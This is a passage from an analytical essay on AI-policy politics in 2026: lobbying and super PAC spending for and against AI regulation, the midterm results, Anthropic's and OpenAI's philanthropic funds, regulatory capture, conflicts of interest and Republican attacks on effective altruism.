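Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. But Anthropic had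 nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI had nearly doubled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

A charity that chooses to have the tax authorities judge its lobbying by its spending may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Meta spent nearly six times that in three months. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations from January to March (*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year, not much less than Humanity AI's average annual budget for all its work.

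These comparisons exaggerate the companies' advantage somewhat. A charity can publish research and give invited testimony without using up its lobbying allowance, and an allied 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit. Companies' lobbying totals also cover every subject, so some of Meta's spending may have been unrelated to AI. Nor do companies always lobby against AI regulation. Anthropic has supported safety rules, which Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overlooked when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. His claim is also clearly untrue of elections.

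### The super PACs

Lobbyists try to persuade people who already hold office, while super PACs try to affect who gets elected. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state ones. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

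A rival network, Public First, supports candidates from both parties who favour stronger safeguards. Brad Carson of ARI is one of its leaders. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs.

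Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic's money pays for advertisements about legislation, the nonprofit can put more of its other donors' money into elections.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC backed by technology workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October it had raised $11.7 million, including money for its own 501(c)(4).

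Several people and groups have tried to add up what each side spent. In October 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put the AI safety total at $48 million, including Guardrails Alliance and gifts from individual researchers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, used federal records up to 6 November, and *AI & data centers* (PaidForPolitics, 2026), from the PaidForPolitics website, used records up to 11 November.

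| Count | For lighter regulation | For stronger regulation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi | Not counted | $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors |
| Gage | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | AI-focused super PACs |
| PaidForPolitics | $36.0 million | $26.8 million | The two main networks, without Guardrails Alliance |

The counts differ on which side spent more, mainly because PaidForPolitics leaves out Guardrails Alliance and other allies of Public First. Gage's figure for the industry side matches, to the nearest $100,000, what PaidForPolitics counts as spent in favour of candidates, so it may leave out the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against one candidate, Alex Bores. Even with that money added, advocates of stronger regulation spent at least as much on elections as the industry's network did.

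Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of over $180 million in donations from AI companies, their executives and investors. This total covers donations rather than spending and counts Anthropic as part of the industry, so it does not show how much money is available to oppose regulation.

The Campaign Legal Center objects to a few rich donors drowning out everyone else, whatever rules those donors want, so it counts Anthropic. On that view, Anthropic's money could crowd out AI ethics even while supporting regulation, because candidates would hear most about the risks that concern Anthropic.

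### Does AI ethics have anything comparable?

AI ethics has influence but "no political spending", according to Gage. Tax law is part of the reason. Most AI ethics groups are charities, as are the foundations that support them, and charities may not take part in election campaigns. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, for example, cannot give to a super PAC.

AI safety charities face the same rule, but AI safety also has wealthy supporters who can give their own money to super PACs. AI ethics has no known group of donors like this. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich opponent might attack them for speaking.

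Guardrails Alliance comes closest to spending on behalf of AI ethics. Its backers include two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Gage classes it as "AI Populist" rather than AI safety, along with Tomorrow Together, a super PAC whose leaders include a former aide to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Both groups see the problem as who controls AI, which is close to AI ethics' concern about concentrated corporate power. Curi, however, counts the same money as AI safety spending.

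Guardrails has not made discrimination its main demand, though. In October its sister organisation, Guardrails Action, joined progressive groups in warning candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026).

This difference could affect which bills politicians are willing to sponsor. When the industry attacked Bores, who had co-written New York's frontier safety law, a network with about $15 million supported him. The sponsor of a bill on hiring software cannot count on such help. Eliosoff fears that the threat of industry spending will silence candidates, but that fear applies more strongly to AI ethics than to the agenda he supports.

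### What the November results showed

Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June despite Public First's money. Leading the Future had defeated a prominent critic, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's network then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. The most expensive was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with just over $20 million unspent.

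By PaidForPolitics' count, 69% of the industry network's outside spending in general-election races with a declared result backed the winner. That share is high because so much of the money went to safe seats, which makes it a misleading measure of success.

The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten people whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost. (Gage counts eleven because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.) But nine were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so most of them might have lost anyway. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat from California. A Democratic wave can't explain his loss, so it is better evidence that the spending mattered, though it is only one race.

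Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of respondents said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Merchant (2026) notes in *A generative election* that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran broadcast advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

Disputes over data centres are mainly about electricity, water and quality of life, so they concern present harms in a broad sense. Opponents of data centres had more success at the ballot box than campaigners on any other AI issue, without an AI ethics super PAC. But blocking a data centre does not help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a loan.

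*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. This may matter more for AI ethics than any super PAC, since Republican opposition has been the main obstacle to federal rules on discrimination by AI. Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings on the subject from January 2027. Democrats can't enact much alone, because President Trump can veto bills and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

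Some Republicans want to compete for the same voters. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026), once Trump's press secretary, urged the party to turn Trump's existing AI policy into law so that it could win on the issue by 2028. He was writing about AI safety, which suggests that safety has a better chance than civil rights of becoming something both parties want credit for.

### Fortunes that will turn into philanthropy

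Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake worth $75 billion at that valuation.

Anthropic will own the fund outright, Olson explains, and will be able to use it to support nonprofits or pay people directly. The company says the fund might address AI's effects on jobs. It has already committed $200 million to that problem and thinks "bolder approaches may be needed", but has not said what they would be. It plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company, and says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

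Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matched donations from early employees at three to one. The promise to stay out of politics covers only the fund's shares, not these people's personal wealth, so Amodei could still give to another super PAC. AI safety will probably receive more of this private money than AI ethics because the founders and some of the staff have close ties to effective altruism.

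The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion. The Campaign Legal Center put OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion in September, which would make the stake worth about twice as much. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks. The foundation's grants to nonprofits that serve local communities are small by comparison.

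Neither company has promised money specifically for work on discrimination or surveillance, but even a small share of these sums would be large for the field of AI ethics. If Anthropic's fund gave away 5% of its value each year, roughly the rate US law requires of private foundations, it would give $3.75 billion annually. If 1% of that went to AI ethics, the field would receive $37.5 million a year, more than a third of Humanity AI's average budget.

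AI ethics groups might not take money from Anthropic's fund. The fund is so new that no major group is known to have accepted or refused its money, so any forecast depends on the groups' work and past behaviour. DAIR and the AI Now Institute criticise AI companies as part of their work, and a grant from one of those companies would make that criticism easier to dismiss. Sarah Myers West of AI Now objected even to companies paying part of the cost of AAAS's fellowships. DAIR and AI Now can also afford to refuse the money while Humanity AI and its members support them.

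Groups that help people directly are more likely to apply for this money. More than 200 nonprofits have received money from the OpenAI Foundation, so evidently many don't object to taking it. A union or a legal aid office might use Anthropic's money to retrain workers replaced by AI, then use other funds to campaign against software that fires workers. The Partnership on AI already works with companies, so it would have less to lose than DAIR by taking the money.

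Money from AI companies could divide AI ethics. If Anthropic's fund pays generously for help with lost jobs but nothing for challenges to discriminatory algorithms, groups that work on both will be tempted to do more of the first. The field's income would rise, but its work most critical of the industry would grow more slowly because of the companies' funding choices rather than competition from AI safety.

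### Regulatory capture

Critics have suspected for years that AI companies want rules that suit themselves. In 2023, Deborah Raji raised this concern about government licences for advanced models. A developer would have to pay for lawyers, testers and security before earning anything from its model. OpenAI can afford that more easily than a start-up or a university, so licensing would help protect OpenAI from competition.

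In October 2026, Timnit Gebru made almost the opposite complaint, that AI companies want to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. The two complaints are compatible, because a company could accept special rules for AI and hope that following them will help it defend against lawsuits.

Some conservatives agree with Raji about licences without sharing her other concerns. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers think Anthropic is using safety to shut out its rivals. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Regulatory capture usually means that an industry takes over rules that somebody else wrote to control it, but Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* and describes big business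 as the "father" of these rules.

The usual reply is that frontier safety rules burden the largest companies most. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require continuous outside assessment only of the very largest developers, so a start-up could ignore that duty for years. This answers Raji's objection fairly well, but not all of Lewis's, because a rule can still favour one large company over another. If Anthropic already tests its models as a law requires, the law will cost it less than it costs a large competitor that doesn't.

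Spending on the 2026 elections is also evidence against a plot by the industry as a whole. If safety laws mainly protected the leading AI companies, Brockman should have wanted them too. Instead he gave $25 million to a group that opposed Bores, one of the laws' authors. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that some OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Worry about AI is a simpler explanation for these donations than a disagreement with Brockman about what makes OpenAI rich. The 2024 survey of AI researchers found that many researchers with no stake in the companies share that worry.

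Cost is at least as much of a problem for rules on present harms. A law requiring bias audits of hiring software applies to both small and large vendors, but large vendors can spread the cost over more customers. Few critics of capture mention that Raji's argument against licences would therefore also count against some of the audits that AI ethics groups want, unless the law exempts small companies or makes audits cheap for them.

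### Conflicts of interest

Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and is the main funder of groups that advise governments on how to regulate it. Critics infer that those groups may recommend rules that raise the value of his shares. The usual reply is that he has pledged the returns to charity, so he has no personal profit to protect.

That addresses greed but not the whole conflict of interest. A foundation might hold $1 billion in Anthropic shares that it intends to spend on AI safety. A law that stopped the training of more powerful models might halve their price, leaving the foundation $500 million less for future grants. Its staff could be sincere and still find reasons to prefer audits to a pause, and so could anyone who hopes for a grant from Anthropic's co-founders.

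Some people who fear AI catastrophe make this criticism themselves. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in AI Frontiers on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, argues that effective altruists have let their ties to the industry become too strong and are too willing to accept a future that belongs to machines. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The magazine has also published an essay by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs.

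Open Philanthropy funded Hendrycks's organisation in 2022 and 2023, so his essay shows that a former grantee can attack ideas popular in effective altruism. However, grants from several years ago put less pressure on a grantee than a pending renewal would.

It is hard to test whether the conflict changes what funders do, because a funder that held Anthropic shares might avoid groups that campaign for a pause, but so might one that held none and thought a pause would fail. Comparing Coefficient Giving's grantees with AI safety groups that have other donors would give better evidence. If the grantees criticised OpenAI's mistakes much more often than similar mistakes by Anthropic, and the other groups did not, the conflict would be the likely reason.

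AI ethics is also exposed to this problem, though less so. Pierre Omidyar's fortune came from eBay, and many foundations hold technology shares in their endowments. Moskovitz's case differs in the size of his role in one field and in his direct stake in one of the few companies that frontier rules would cover.

### The attack from the right

Republican attacks on effective altruism intensified after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that have drawn more than 173 million views. Within days Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "hoax". The Pentagon and White House turned against effective altruism soon afterwards.

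Critics examined the movement's funding and its old writings. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that supporters of Anthropic were funding organisations that warn about AI. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post in which Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. The post makes people who ask for regulation look strange, though it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a virus.

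AI safety advocates made the same charge in return. Tyler Johnston, an AI safety campaigner and so not a neutral observer, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted posts by dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety is part of the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people with ties to the White House, Leading the Future or Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund Leading the Future.

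This is good evidence that people linked to the industry spread the attacks, but weak evidence that they organised them. Critics acting on their own would also have responded to the biggest AI story of the year as soon as it broke. Johnston chose accounts because they promoted the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics had industry ties. He found some with no known ties, including a few on the left who see safety fears as industry hype. He also accepts that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny.

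### Which agenda do these attacks weaken?

People in AI ethics had already made some of the complaints about billionaires and effective altruism that are aimed at AI safety. Crozier's report about Anthropic's allies has much in common with Politico's 2023 investigation of Horizon, which covered AI ethics researchers' views at length. But the critics draw opposite conclusions from similar facts, since Raji wanted better rules and Leading the Future wants fewer.

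AI ethics could therefore gain from attacks on who pays for AI safety but lose from the other attacks. A Republican who calls AI safety "woke" assumes that the listener already dislikes laws against discrimination. One of the nine lines of attack, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, could help people who sue over a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring program, provided courts can apply the old laws to AI. But it would also give Congress a reason to reject the AI Civil Rights Act.

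The attacks don't seem to have turned the public against AI safety, to judge by the September polls and the November election. AI safety has more to lose among Republican politicians. Its organisations have placed fellows in Republican offices, and Public First spent money on Republican candidates, hoping to pass laws with bipartisan support. AI ethics had already lost most of its influence with Republicans by early 2025, so attacks on effective altruism can hardly reduce it further.

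AI ethics would not necessarily gain when AI safety loses support. If Republican senators become afraid to vote for a safety bill because Anthropic supports it, that bill may fall short of 60 votes. The AI Civil Rights Act would also need Republican votes, and the same senators would be unlikely to vote for it.
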